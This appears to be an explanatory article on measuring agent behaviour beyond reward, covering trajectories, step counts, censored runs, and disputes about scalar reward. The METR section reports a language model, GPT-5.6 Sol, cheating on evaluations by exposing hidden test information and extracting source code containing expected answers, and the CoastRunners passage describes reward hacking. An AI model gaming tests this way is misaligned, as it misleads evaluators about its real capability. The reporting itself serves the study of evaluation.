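# Measuring what learned agents do beyond their reward: action counts, repeatability and diversity of solutions

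## Trajectories, returns and behavioural statistics

A behavioural statistic is a number that describes what a learned agent did while attempting a task, regardless of its score. Examples include how many actions the agent took, how often it repeated itself, whether it acts the same way on a second attempt, and how many different ways of succeeding it finds. Researchers compute these statistics for robots and game-playing programs that learn by trial and error, and for language-model agents that act by issuing commands or calling other software. Evaluations of both kinds of agent usually give one figure, an average reward or a success rate, while behavioural statistics are calculated from recordings of the attempts behind that figure.

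### Agents, runs and returns

An agent acts in an environment, such as a maze, a video game or a booking system. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes their interaction as a loop in which the agent's policy maps its internal state to an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent updates its state before acting again.

The policy is the rule, learned or programmed, that the agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same input. A stochastic policy gives each action a probability, and the agent samples an action according to these probabilities; π(a | o) is the probability of action a after observation o.

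A run is one attempt at a task from start to finish. A trajectory is the record of a run: observations, actions and rewards in order. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of the company's beginner's guide to reinforcement learning, notes that people also call trajectories episodes or rollouts, and the same two words often serve for the run itself. If s₀, s₁ and so on are the successive states of the environment, and a₀, a₁ and so on the actions, then the probability of a trajectory τ under policy π is

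P(τ | π) = ρ₀(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

where ρ₀ gives the chance of each starting state. Only the π terms belong to the agent. The rest is the environment, so an erratic-looking set of trajectories can come from a steady policy in a changeable world.

After each action, the environment gives the agent a reward, a number that indicates how good or bad the current situation is. The return is the total reward of a run. Later rewards are often discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues use a maze where the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.95. An agent that reached the goal on its third action would have a return of 0.95², or about 0.90, and one that reached it on its fourth would have a return of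 about 0.86. Without discounting, an agent would have the same return whether it reached the goal in 100 steps or 1,000.

The expected return, J(π), is the average return over all the trajectories a policy could produce, weighted by their probability. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy that maximises J(π). Realistic tasks have too many possible trajectories to list, so evaluators estimate J(π) with the mean return over a number of runs. The success rate is the share of runs that succeed. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for everything else, with no discount, the mean return equals the success rate.

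Researchers and developers working with language-model agents use different terms for most of these concepts. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a trial and the trajectory a transcript, which also includes the model's reasoning and tool calls. It defines the agent as the model together with its harness, the software that feeds it inputs and carries out its actions, so the same model in a new harness is a different agent. The guide also distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, a transcript may end with "Your flight has been booked" even though the database holds no reservation.

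Anthropic gives two metrics based on the success rate. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Both metrics measure only outcomes, not which actions the agent took.

"Run" can be confusing because it can mean either a single attempt or a whole experiment. Patterson and colleagues use it for a whole experiment, in which one agent may learn over thousands of episodes. Calling this a "training run" distinguishes it from a single attempt. They also distinguish an agent, an individual learner, from an algorithm, the procedure that produces a set of agents. Two agents from the same algorithm can differ because their neural networks started from different random values or because they encountered different data while learning.

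### The lever box

A small invented task makes the statistics easy to calculate by hand. A box has three levers, A, B and C, and a door, D. Each action is one press of a lever or the door. Pressing D opens the door if the levers pressed since the start of the run, or since the last reset, form the sequence A B, B C or C A, ignoring immediate repeats. Otherwise, pressing D resets the box. Opening the door gives a reward of 1, the only reward in the task, and ends the run. A run that has not succeeded ends after 10 actions.

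Two trained agents, no longer learning, make ten runs each.

| Agent | Actions in the run | Number of runs | Return of each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B D | 8 | 1 |
| 1 | A A A A A A A A A A | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | A B D | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | B C D | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | C A D | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A A B D | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | C B D A C D B A D C | 2 | 0 |

Both agents succeed in eight runs out of ten, so both have a mean return of 0.8. The sequence A A B D works because the second A is an immediate repeat. In its failed runs, Agent 2 tries C B, A C and B A, each of which is a working pair in reverse. It resets the box each time and has one action left over. Agent 1 never touches the door in its failed runs. Both policies must be stochastic, because the box responds identically every time and every run starts from the same state, so a fixed deterministic policy would produce ten identical runs.

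The box resembles OpenLock, a published task from research on causal learning. *Theory-based Causal Transfer* (2019) describes a version in which a door unlocks after a particular sequence of levers. Grey levers matter and white ones never do, and the agent has to work this out itself. *Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenLock to four language models. There are seven levers, and the model has 30 attempts to find three solutions. Each attempt consists of two lever actions and a try at the door. In one layout, a single lever has to come first and any of three can follow it. In the other, any of three can come first and a single lever has to follow.

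With the task described in text, Gemini-3-Flash found all three solutions every time, in 9.08 attempts on average. In the earlier human experiment that Xiang and colleagues use for comparison, 65% of the 80 participants found all three, and the average was 20.66 attempts. An agent must find every solution to succeed at OpenLock. The lever box gives full reward each time an agent repeats the same solution, so Agent 1 does as well there as Agent 2, but an agent that opened the door only by A B D would fail OpenLock.

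### Three levels of measurement

A behavioural statistic can take in one trajectory, several runs of one agent, or several trained agents. Each needs different data.

Sequence length, action efficiency, repetition and the mix of actions can each be calculated from a single trajectory, though analysts normally average them over many runs. In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, Banerjee and Raichura (2026) compute twelve such numbers for software-engineering agents, including the number of steps, the longest streak of identical consecutive messages and the ratio of distinct messages to all messages. Anthropic lists turns, tool calls and tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) as quantities to log for each trial.

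Some properties can be measured only by comparing several runs. Suppose one agent always opens the lever box with A B D, and another switches between A B D, B C D and C A D. Every run of either agent has three actions and no repeats, so sequence length and repetition are the same for both, and the difference shows only across runs. Repeatability, the number of distinct solutions and the effective number of solutions are also properties of a set of runs. Tests that separate a memorised sequence from a learned response need several runs too, because they compare runs under altered conditions. Many of these statistics compare pairs of runs, and ten runs give 45 pairs.

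Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, run each task several times and separately measure whether the agent succeeds consistently, uses the same actions in the same proportions, takes them in the same order, and keeps its costs steady. *GraphACM* (2026) compares runs in more detail by matching the points at which they were in the same state. In one household task, the 60 actions from ten successful runs merge into 11 distinct states. At the start, five runs looked around and five went straight to a countertop. The agreement score there is 0.44, which equals the share of pairs of runs that made the same choice (20 of 45). Later, all ten runs reached a second countertop and acted identically from then on.

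At this level, an agent's measured consistency can depend on whether its runs attempt the same task. Banerjee and Raichura train a classifier to predict success from their twelve numbers, then calculate how much each number raised or lowered each prediction. They score an agent by how similar these patterns are between its trajectories. Values near 1 indicate close similarity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.766 across different tasks and 0.564 on repeated attempts at one task. An agent built on the 405-billion-parameter Llama model showed the reverse order, scoring 0.071 across tasks and 0.348 within them. A claim that an agent "behaves consistently" should therefore specify whether it compares runs within one task or across tasks. The gap between Claude and Llama is harder to interpret, because all the Llama agents ran in the same harness and the models' own contribution cannot be separated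 from it.

Measuring training repeatability requires several trained agents. An algorithm might produce three agents for the lever box, one that always presses A B D, one that always presses B C D and one that always presses C A D. Each agent is perfectly repeatable, but it is hard to predict what a fourth would do. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes variation across training runs, variation across repeated runs of one fixed policy, and fluctuation over time within a training run. However, its metrics take performance scores as input, so they would show no variation in the final scores of these three agents, since all three always succeed.

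An average over trained agents can be unrepresentative of most of them. Patterson and colleagues trained many agents with DQN, a widely used algorithm, on Mountain Car, in which a simulated car has to get up a hill. The mean was around 425 steps to the goal, but few agents were close to it. The most likely figure for any one agent was about 500, and some agents needed only 250.

A behaviour descriptor is a short list of numbers that places a trajectory or a policy in a space of behaviours. A single trajectory can have a descriptor, but measuring diversity requires descriptors from several runs or several agents. Counts of distinct solutions can also pool the runs of many agents.

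### Behaviour as a function of the policy

All of these statistics start from recorded runs. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, whose title is short for behavior-explainable reinforcement learning, start from the policy. They wanted a way to ask why an agent has a certain habit, and found that earlier work on explaining agents had no formal definition of a habit to ask about. Their definition is very general. Given a task, a behaviour measure is any function

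m: Π → ℝ

where Π is the set of all policies and ℝ the real numbers. It assigns each policy one number, and a larger number means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. The idea comes from evolutionary computation, where researchers had long mapped policies to points in a space in order to search for varied solutions.

The definition fits a view that Rachum and colleagues take from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, that a behaviour is a tendency to act in certain ways in certain situations. Such a behaviour consists of actions, recurs over many episodes, comes in degrees, and concerns only some situations or kinds of action. One of their examples is a recommender that works well except that it plays the same song for 10% of requests. The frequency needs explaining, but no single recommendation does, because the song itself is fine.

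Their practical measures all average some function of the policy's output over a fixed set of observations. For tailgating, the set contains observations in which the car ahead is close, and the measure is the average of 1 − π(slow down | o). A researcher can compute this without having to run the agent, which removes the chance variation between runs and makes it possible to calculate how the measure would change with each parameter of the policy.

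For the lever box, a simple measure of behaviour is the probability that the agent presses A first. With access to the policy, one could read this probability directly, but the table gives only estimates from ten runs per agent. Agent 1 pressed A first in all ten runs and Agent 2 in five. With so few runs, Agent 2's true probability could easily be 0.3 or 0.7.

Which statistics count as behaviour measures depends on how strictly one reads the definition. Rachum and colleagues offer expected return as one way to understand a behaviour measure, and return depends on how the environment responds as well as on the agent. If expected return counts, so do the expected value of any statistic computed from one run, such as the number of actions, and the expected similarity of two runs of one agent. Elsewhere, though, they describe behaviour measures as depending on action probabilities alone, which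 would exclude all of these. Training repeatability is excluded on either reading because it takes several policies as input and the definition allows only one.

The main weakness is the fixed set of observations, as Rachum and colleagues acknowledge. One policy may begin to overtake 20 metres behind the next car and another at 10 metres. A measure built on observations at 20 metres will then give the second policy a misleadingly low score. Worse, a policy may hardly ever meet the chosen observations, and its behaviour there after training can be arbitrary. For example, Agent 1 never presses A A B in its ten runs. Its policy may still assign a probability to pressing D at that point, but that probability would be a poor guide to how Agent 1 behaves in practice. Overtaking also takes several actions at different moments, so a measure has to combine probabilities from several observations,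 whereas a trajectory already contains the whole manoeuvre in order.

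## Why agents with the same reward can behave differently

The return reduces a whole trajectory to a single number, so the trajectory cannot be recovered from the return alone. Comparing agents on a single number has three further problems. An agent can earn a high return by doing something nobody wanted, a score that combines several quantities depends on the weight each one gets, and evaluators have to decide which runs count as successes.

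### One return, many trajectories

In the lever box, 23,607 action sequences open the door within the limit of ten actions, and each has a return of 1. Three take only three actions: A B D, B C D and C A D. Nine take four, including A A B D and D A B D. In the second of these, the first press of the door only resets the box. Most sequences are much longer, because an agent can fail several times before it succeeds, and 17,595 take all ten actions.

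Discounting would give the short and long sequences different returns, but all the ten-action sequences would still have the same return, and so would the three shortest. Averaging over runs discards more information. In a task that gives partial credit, a mean return of 0.8 could come from an agent that gets 0.8 every time or from one that gets 1 in eight of ten runs and 0 in the rest.

How much this matters depends on the task. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) argue in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* that a high score in the video game Pong is good evidence that an agent can return the ball, because there is only one way to score well. Their own task, ForageWorld, allows many strategies. An agent looks for food and water on a 96-by-96 grid while avoiding predators. The food patches run out and refill slowly, and after each death the agent starts again in a new arena.

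The performance curves showed that the agents had learned to survive, but not how. Simmons-Edler and colleagues then divided the agents' paths into segments and found that agents consistently began by looping out from their starting point and back, each time in a new direction, and later travelled mostly straight between food patches they had already found. The reward included nothing for exploring. However, the researchers had also trained the agents to track their own position, and they report that this extra objective encouraged animal-like behaviour, so the need to survive may not fully explain the loops.

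### High returns from behaviour nobody wanted

Researchers still introduce this problem with a case OpenAI published in 2016. Its agent had learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it, though most people would take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

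The agent was not the better racer, despite its higher score, and measuring the share of the course it covered would have shown this.

DeepMind (2020) explains the boat's circling in CoastRunners as a failure of reward shaping, which means giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Shaping is safe if it is potential-based, meaning that every state has a fixed value, its potential, and the bonus for a move is the change in potential. Without discounting, a boat that circled would then gain no net bonus, because it would end at the potential it started with. The targets in CoastRunners gave a reward on every circuit, so circling became the best policy.

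The game's score may be a reasonable guide to how well people play, because they hit targets as they race the course, so those with higher scores probably race better. The talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) defines reward hacking as occurring when a substitute reward fits the true objective within some usual range of behaviour, but an agent that pursues it does worse at the true objective outside that range. Checking a reward against human play is therefore weak evidence about what an agent will do with it. *Multi-faceted Performance Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (Nkhumise, 2026) concludes that evaluators in robotics should also watch the trained agent carry out the task.

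### The weights in a combined score

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by adding other quantities to the score, but then they have to choose weights. Suppose one agent succeeds in 90% of its runs and takes 40 steps on average, while another succeeds in 80% and takes 15. One way to combine the two measures is to count a success as 1 and charge a cost c for every step:

score = success rate − c × mean number of steps

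The first agent scores 0.90 − 40c and the second 0.80 − 15c. The scores are equal when 0.10 = 25c, so the agents swap ranks at c = 0.004.

| Cost per step | 90% success, 40 steps | 80% success, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 0.004 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.010 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Each agent's behavior is the same in every row. A penalty of 0.004 per step makes one success worth 250 steps, which might be far too strict for moves in a free simulator and far too lenient for calls to expensive software. A reader who has only the combined score cannot tell which penalty the evaluator used or whether a different one would have reversed the result.

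Published reward functions contain many such exchange rates. CAGE 2 is a simulated computer network in which agents learn to defend against an attacker. Its standard reward subtracts 1 point for restoring a machine, the same penalty as leaving an enterprise machine compromised for one step or an ordinary user's machine compromised for ten. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) argue that these equivalences bias what agents learn. They call the values in a similar simulator arbitrary and find no clear justification for their size.

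Designers can check how much the weight on a reward term affects the ranking of runs. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes search agents whose reward is the F1 score of the answer, a measure of its overlap with the correct one, plus 0.25 times a measure of progress in finding documents. Both measures run from 0 to 1, so a perfect answer always outranks a completely wrong one. When F1 scores are closer, the progress term can reverse the order. For example, an answer with an F1 of 0.6 and full progress scores 0.85, which beats an F1 of 0.8 with no progress. To help choose the weight, the researchers applied several values to 3,840 saved runs and counted how often the order reversed among 2,617 pairs with unequal F1 scores.

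### The rule for scoring a run

Even a plain success rate depends on what the evaluator counts as a success. In June 2026 the research organisation METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The same set of attempts gave three very different estimates, depending on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated.

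| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness.

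The choice of rule also changes Sol's rank. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours is about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. Discarding the disputed attempts left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, and the confidence interval became very wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of existing models.

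How often a model cheats is a behavioural statistic, and here it is arguably more useful than the time horizon. It needs careful interpretation, because METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect it.

### Measuring exploration and similarity to people

*Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020) is an early attempt to compare agents on several measures at once. It uses recordings of seven agents in three Atari games and five of those agents in Minecraft, a total of 26 pairings of agent and game and about 2.1 billion time steps. One agent did nothing, one acted at random, and one learned from the game's own reward. The other four each used one of two curiosity methods, which reward an agent for reaching situations it predicts badly. Each method had one version with the game's reward and one without.

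To make images countable, Matusch and colleagues shrank each one to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness. They then calculated four numbers besides reward. Human similarity is the number of distinct images that both the agent and human players saw, divided by the number that either saw. Input entropy measures how widely the agent's experience was spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of time steps that showed image i. Information gain measures how much the agent's experience revealed about which images follow which actions. Empowerment measures how strongly its actions influenced the next image.

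| Measure | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Input entropy and information gain were better indicators than reward of whether an agent saw what people see. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game that requires long-term planning, the agent that did nothing and a curiosity agent trained without the game's reward both had a reward of zero to four decimal places. Their input entropies were 1.90 and 7.91, the values for agents that divide their time equally among about 7 and about 2,700 images, respectively. In the submarine game Seaquest, the agent trained on reward alone earned about five times as much reward as the random agent but was only half as similar to human players as the random agent was.

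These results have several weaknesses. The numbers cover each agent's whole training history, including the early period when it had learned almost nothing, so they do not describe the finished policy. The human recordings contained about 250,000 frames per Atari game, compared with 100 million for each agent, and it is unknown what instructions the players received. The shrunken images also do not capture meaning. In Minecraft, the random agent had the highest input entropy, and turning the camera is enough to produce many new images. Human similarity and input entropy both depend on the images an agent reached, and this may explain part of their correlation.

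### Measuring what cyber-defence agents do

Bates and colleagues studied how the choice of reward function affects behaviour. They trained agents in two simulators: Yawning Titan, with networks of 2 to 50 machines, and MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE 2 with 13 machines. They tested five reward functions in Yawning Titan and four in MiniCAGE. Some were dense, with penalties for many events, and others were sparse, with a reward or penalty only in particular situations. The team trained each configuration 25 times and evaluated the final policies over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

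Returns from different reward functions are not comparable, so the study used a common ground-truth score. The score for each step is the number of compromised machines during the step or at its end, whichever is larger, so lower is better. The count during the step matters because an attacker can compromise a machine and the defender can restore it before the simulator calculates the reward.

A perfect return can give the false impression that a network was never breached. In one Yawning Titan experiment, a sparse reward gave agents 1 point for every step that ended with no compromised machine. When the attacker moved first, agents trained on this reward earned 100 points out of a possible 100, even though an average of 0.9 machines were compromised during each step. No policy could have lowered that average, because the attacker struck in 90% of steps and always succeeded.

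The two best sparse rewards led to average ground-truth scores of 2.00 and 2.69 (lower is better) across all network sizes and orders of play, with decoys available. The dense rewards led to 6.21 and 6.29. Sparseness alone did not ensure a good score, because a third sparse reward, which only penalised the loss of the whole network, did worst at 10.29.

In MiniCAGE, Bates and colleagues also scored agents on the simulator's standard reward. Agents trained on that reward averaged −0.99 per step and agents trained on a sparse reward averaged −1.01, but the two groups behaved very differently. The sparse reward gave 1 point for keeping the attacker out and a 1-point penalty for disruption of the operational server.

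| Average per 100-step episode | Sparse reward | Standard reward |
|---|---|---|
| Restorations of user machines | 62.86 | 16.31 |
| Restorations of enterprise machines | 5.18 | 57.36 |
| All restorations | 75.18 | 85.58 |
| Attacker's privileged access to user machines | 22.16 | 4.20 |
| Attacker's privileged access to enterprise machines | 2.72 | 21.80 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 2.56 | 0.03 |

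The sparse-reward agents countered the attacker on the user machines. The standard-reward agents mostly did so on the enterprise machines, which the attacker reached far more often against them. They also restored more machines, even though only the standard reward penalized restoring. Bates and colleagues regard confining the attacker to user machines as safer because these have the fewest privileges.

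In the last row, however, the agents trained with the standard reward do better. An owner who cared mainly about the operational server would choose them. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that sacrificing enterprise machines might be the best way to protect that server, but they consider this untenable in practice. Their ground-truth score counts every machine equally, so it cannot settle which agents are better. The score is 1.35 for the sparse-reward agents and 1.41 for the others, with overlapping confidence intervals.

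The study is also limited in scope. Calculating the ground-truth score requires information that is available only in a simulator. Episodes begin with an uncompromised or nearly uncompromised network, which makes the sparse reward easy to find. Bates and colleagues do not claim that sparse rewards are better in general.

### Whether a scalar can express any goal

Researchers have a separate, older dispute about whether a single reward could express everything a designer wants. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis of 2004 holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a scalar reward. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, made the broader claim that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward.

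Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when Sutton's claim holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. A reward that depends only on the latest observation and action can represent these preferences if, and only if, they meet five conditions:

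- Completeness: given any two distributions, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: preferring A to B means preferring a mixture of A and C to the same mixture of B and C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in preference, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same first step to A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which can depend on that step but not on A or B.

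When these conditions hold, the value u of a history that begins with step t and continues with h is

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) its discount.

Independence rules out a preference for variety. Suppose a designer of a lever-box agent values A B D and B C D equally but wants the agent to use each in half of its runs. The expected return of the mixture is the average of the two returns, so it cannot be higher than both, and no reward for individual runs can express this preference. The designer would have to treat a series of runs as one long history and reward new solutions, which requires a record of earlier runs.

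*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that no reward of this memoryless kind can express some tasks. In one example, an agent should take different actions in two states, but it does not matter which action goes with which state. If both acceptable policies are optimal, each action must be optimal in each state, so an agent that takes the same action in both states is also optimal. Bowling and colleagues show that this goal breaks the fifth condition. Maximising one reward while keeping the average of another above a limit can break independence and continuity.

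*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues, in reply to Silver and colleagues, that agents should receive several separate rewards. It accepts that a scalar can represent a weighted sum of objectives, but no choice of weights can select certain compromises. Suppose the step-penalty example included a third agent that succeeds in 84% of runs and takes 30 steps. With a penalty of c per step, it would score 0.84 − 30c, which beats the 90% agent only when c is above 0.006 and the 80% agent only when c is below about 0.0027. No penalty meets both conditions, so the third agent never ranks first, even though a user who can allow at most 35 steps would choose it.

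Vamplew and colleagues also point to strict priorities, such as a taxi that compares the punctuality of two options only if they are equally safe. Such a priority breaks continuity because no gain in punctuality makes up for even a tiny increase in risk. They also argue that an agent with separate rewards can adapt quickly when priorities change. They concede that a scalar reward is enough for some abilities, including imitation and the basic development of language.

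The two sides largely agree on the mathematics. Bowling and colleagues accept that several rewards can express goals that a single reward cannot, but argue that these extra goals violate at least one of their conditions. The disagreement is about whether a goal should have to meet those conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that accepting the reward hypothesis means excluding goals that cannot be compared or that share no common scale. Completeness is the hardest condition to defend, because a person who cannot rank justice against mercy is not obviously irrational. Strict priorities are a weaker objection in practice. A taxi that put safety absolutely first would rarely drive, so most designers accept some trade-off between risk and punctuality.

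Both positions concern how to define a goal, and neither implies that a score describes behaviour. If a reward perfectly expresses a designer's preferences, the designer considers two policies with equal expected return equally good. The policies can still act differently. For example, one agent may always press A B D and another B C D. Bowling and colleagues distinguish the expression of a goal from the behaviour that emerges in pursuing it. Separate rewards for success and number of steps would not distinguish the two agents either, because they would score the same on both.

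### The case for a single number

Choosing one agent to deploy requires a ranking, and several separate measures often don't give one. The agent with 90% success is better on one measure and the agent with 15 steps is better on the other, so whoever chooses must weigh success against steps, even if they never write down the weighting. Publishing a formula at least lets other people examine that weighting. A common score also let Bates and colleagues compare agents trained on five different rewards.

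Choosing a single statistic in advance also limits selective reporting. If a developer compares two identical agents on twelve independent statistics, each with a 5% chance of showing a false difference, the chance of at least one false difference is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The developer could then publish only the statistic that showed a difference.

This protection depends on fixing the scoring rule as well as the measure. METR's standard method already counted cheating as failure, so the 11.3-hour figure is more defensible than the other two, despite its uncertainty. In the MiniCAGE comparison, the standard-reward agents had a slightly better mean reward per step, but the sparse-reward agents had a better median, at −0.96 compared with −1.09. A researcher who chose between mean and median after seeing both could have declared either group the winner.

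## Counting actions: sequence length, unfinished runs and action efficiency

Sequence length is the number of actions in a run. It depends on what the evaluator counts as one action and on how they treat runs that stopped before the agent succeeded. Comparing lengths across tasks of different sizes requires a reference, such as the shortest possible route or the number of actions that people need.

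### What counts as an action

In the lever box, each press is an action. Xiang and colleagues instead counted attempts in OpenLock, each consisting of three actions. By that rule, Agent 2's failed run of ten presses would count as three attempts, with one press left over. Gemini-3-Flash needed 9.08 attempts on average, or about 27 actions.

Video games add another unit, the frame. Atari agents commonly choose a move once every four frames, and the software repeats the move in between. At 60 frames per second, a minute of play contains 3,600 frames but only 900 decisions, so the "steps" reported in two papers can differ by a factor of four for the same amount of play.

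Agents built on language models also reason and call tools between moves. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of 135 turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines an action as a turn in which the agent submits a command, move or input that affects the state of the environment. Reasoning steps, tool calls and retries inside the model do not count. One action can return several frames, because a game may show an animation before the next turn.

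Under this definition, an agent can make many more tool calls than actions, or many fewer. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that lets a model look back at old frames, enlarge part of an image or update its notes before it makes a move. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) describes a harness in which the model writes short programs, and one program can make a series of moves. The table gives invented figures for two agents that solve the same puzzle in these two ways.

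| Unit | Agent that moves one step at a time | Agent that writes programs |
|---|---|---|
| Moves in the game | 12 | 15 |
| Tool calls | 30 | 2 |
| Reasoning tokens | 9,000 | 4,000 |

The first agent makes fewer moves, but the second uses less of everything else. The number of moves would probably matter most for a physical robot that wears out, and the number of tokens for a company that pays for them.

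Some ARC-AGI-3 games have an undo button. Undoing a move changes the state of the game, so a mistake and its correction count as two actions. The definition is less clear about whether a click that changes nothing should count. In practice such clicks seem to count, since ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) charts an agent called StochasticGoose that used nearly 350 moves on clicks with no result.

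Researchers in robot navigation often measure distance instead. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) defines trajectory length as the total distance an agent travels, and *F2A-ObjectNav* (2026) specifies that its path lengths are distances, not counts of operations. A robot that turns on the spot ten times before setting off has the same path length as one that leaves immediately, but it takes ten more actions.

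### Step limits and censored runs

Agent 1's successful runs in the lever box take 3.0 actions on average, and Agent 2's take 3.25. If each failed run counts as 10 actions, the averages over all ten runs are 4.4 and 4.6. Neither pair gives the average number of actions the agents need to open the door, because nobody knows how many the failed runs would have taken.

Statisticians call these runs censored. The step limit ended them, so they show only that success would have taken more than 10 actions, if it came at all. The actions in the failed runs give some hints about what would have happened next. Agent 1 pressed A ten times and might have continued forever. Agent 2 had ruled out three pairs of levers, which left only the three that work, and its tenth action was C. If it avoided pairs that had failed, it would press A next and open the door with its twelfth action.

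Suppose that this is what would happen with a limit of 100 actions.

| | Agent 1, limit 10 | Agent 1, limit 100 | Agent 2, limit 10 | Agent 2, limit 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Mean over successful runs | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.25 | 5.0 |
| Mean over all runs | 4.4 | 22.4 | 4.6 | 5.0 |

Agent 2's mean over successful runs gets worse because it now succeeds more often. Agent 1's mean over all runs rises fivefold although its behaviour is the same, so this mean depends mostly on the limit the evaluator chose.

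It is more informative to plot success against steps. For each number of actions t up to the limit, the curve F(t) gives the share of runs that succeeded within t actions. With the original limit of 10, the curves are:

| Actions allowed | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 80% | 60% |
| 4 to 10 | 80% | 80% |

Agent 1 is the better choice for someone who can allow only three actions, and the agents are equally good for anyone who can allow between four and ten. The curve implies nothing about longer runs. If L is the limit, the mean over all runs is the area above the curve:

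mean = Σ [1 − F(t)], summed from t = 0 to t = L − 1

This is 3 × 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 4.4 for Agent 1 and 3 × 1 + 0.4 + 6 × 0.2 = 4.6 for Agent 2. The median is more robust than the mean. Both agents succeed within three actions in at least half of their runs, and this would be true however long the failed runs lasted.

The calculation is harder if some runs had lower limits than others. Suppose that four runs out of ten succeed at step 5, a time limit stops two at step 8, and two of the remaining four succeed at step 12. Treating the two stopped runs as failures gives a success rate of 60% by step 12. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method in medical statistics, instead takes the share of active runs that do not succeed at each of steps 5 and 12, and multiplies these shares. Here, 6/10 × 2/4 = 0.3, so the estimated success rate is 70%. The method assumes that the stopped runs would have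 done as well as the runs that continued, which is unlikely if the software stops runs because the agent is stuck.

Step limits can make a failing agent look efficient. The human reference for the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games totals 17,135 actions. In ARC Prize's official harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used 10,619 actions, about 38% fewer, but scored only 13.33 out of 100. In the full VISTA harness, it finished all 25 games in 9,126 actions. The official harness stops an agent after five times the human count for a level or after 12 hours, and Han and colleagues found that many runs reached one of these limits. They think this partly explains the low action count in a version of the official harness that showed the model images instead of grids of numbers.

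### Averages over successful runs

Leaving out failures also makes comparisons misleading when agents succeed at different tasks. Suppose one agent solves only an easy task, in 3 steps, and another solves the same task in 3 steps and a harder one in 20. Their averages over successes are 3 and 11.5. The second agent looks almost four times slower, though it is equally fast on the task they share and solves one that the first cannot.

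An evaluator can instead compare the agents only on tasks that both solve. This is fair but discards the harder tasks, which may be the most interesting. Reporting the number of tasks both agents solve, and each agent's success rate on the rest, shows how much the comparison leaves out.

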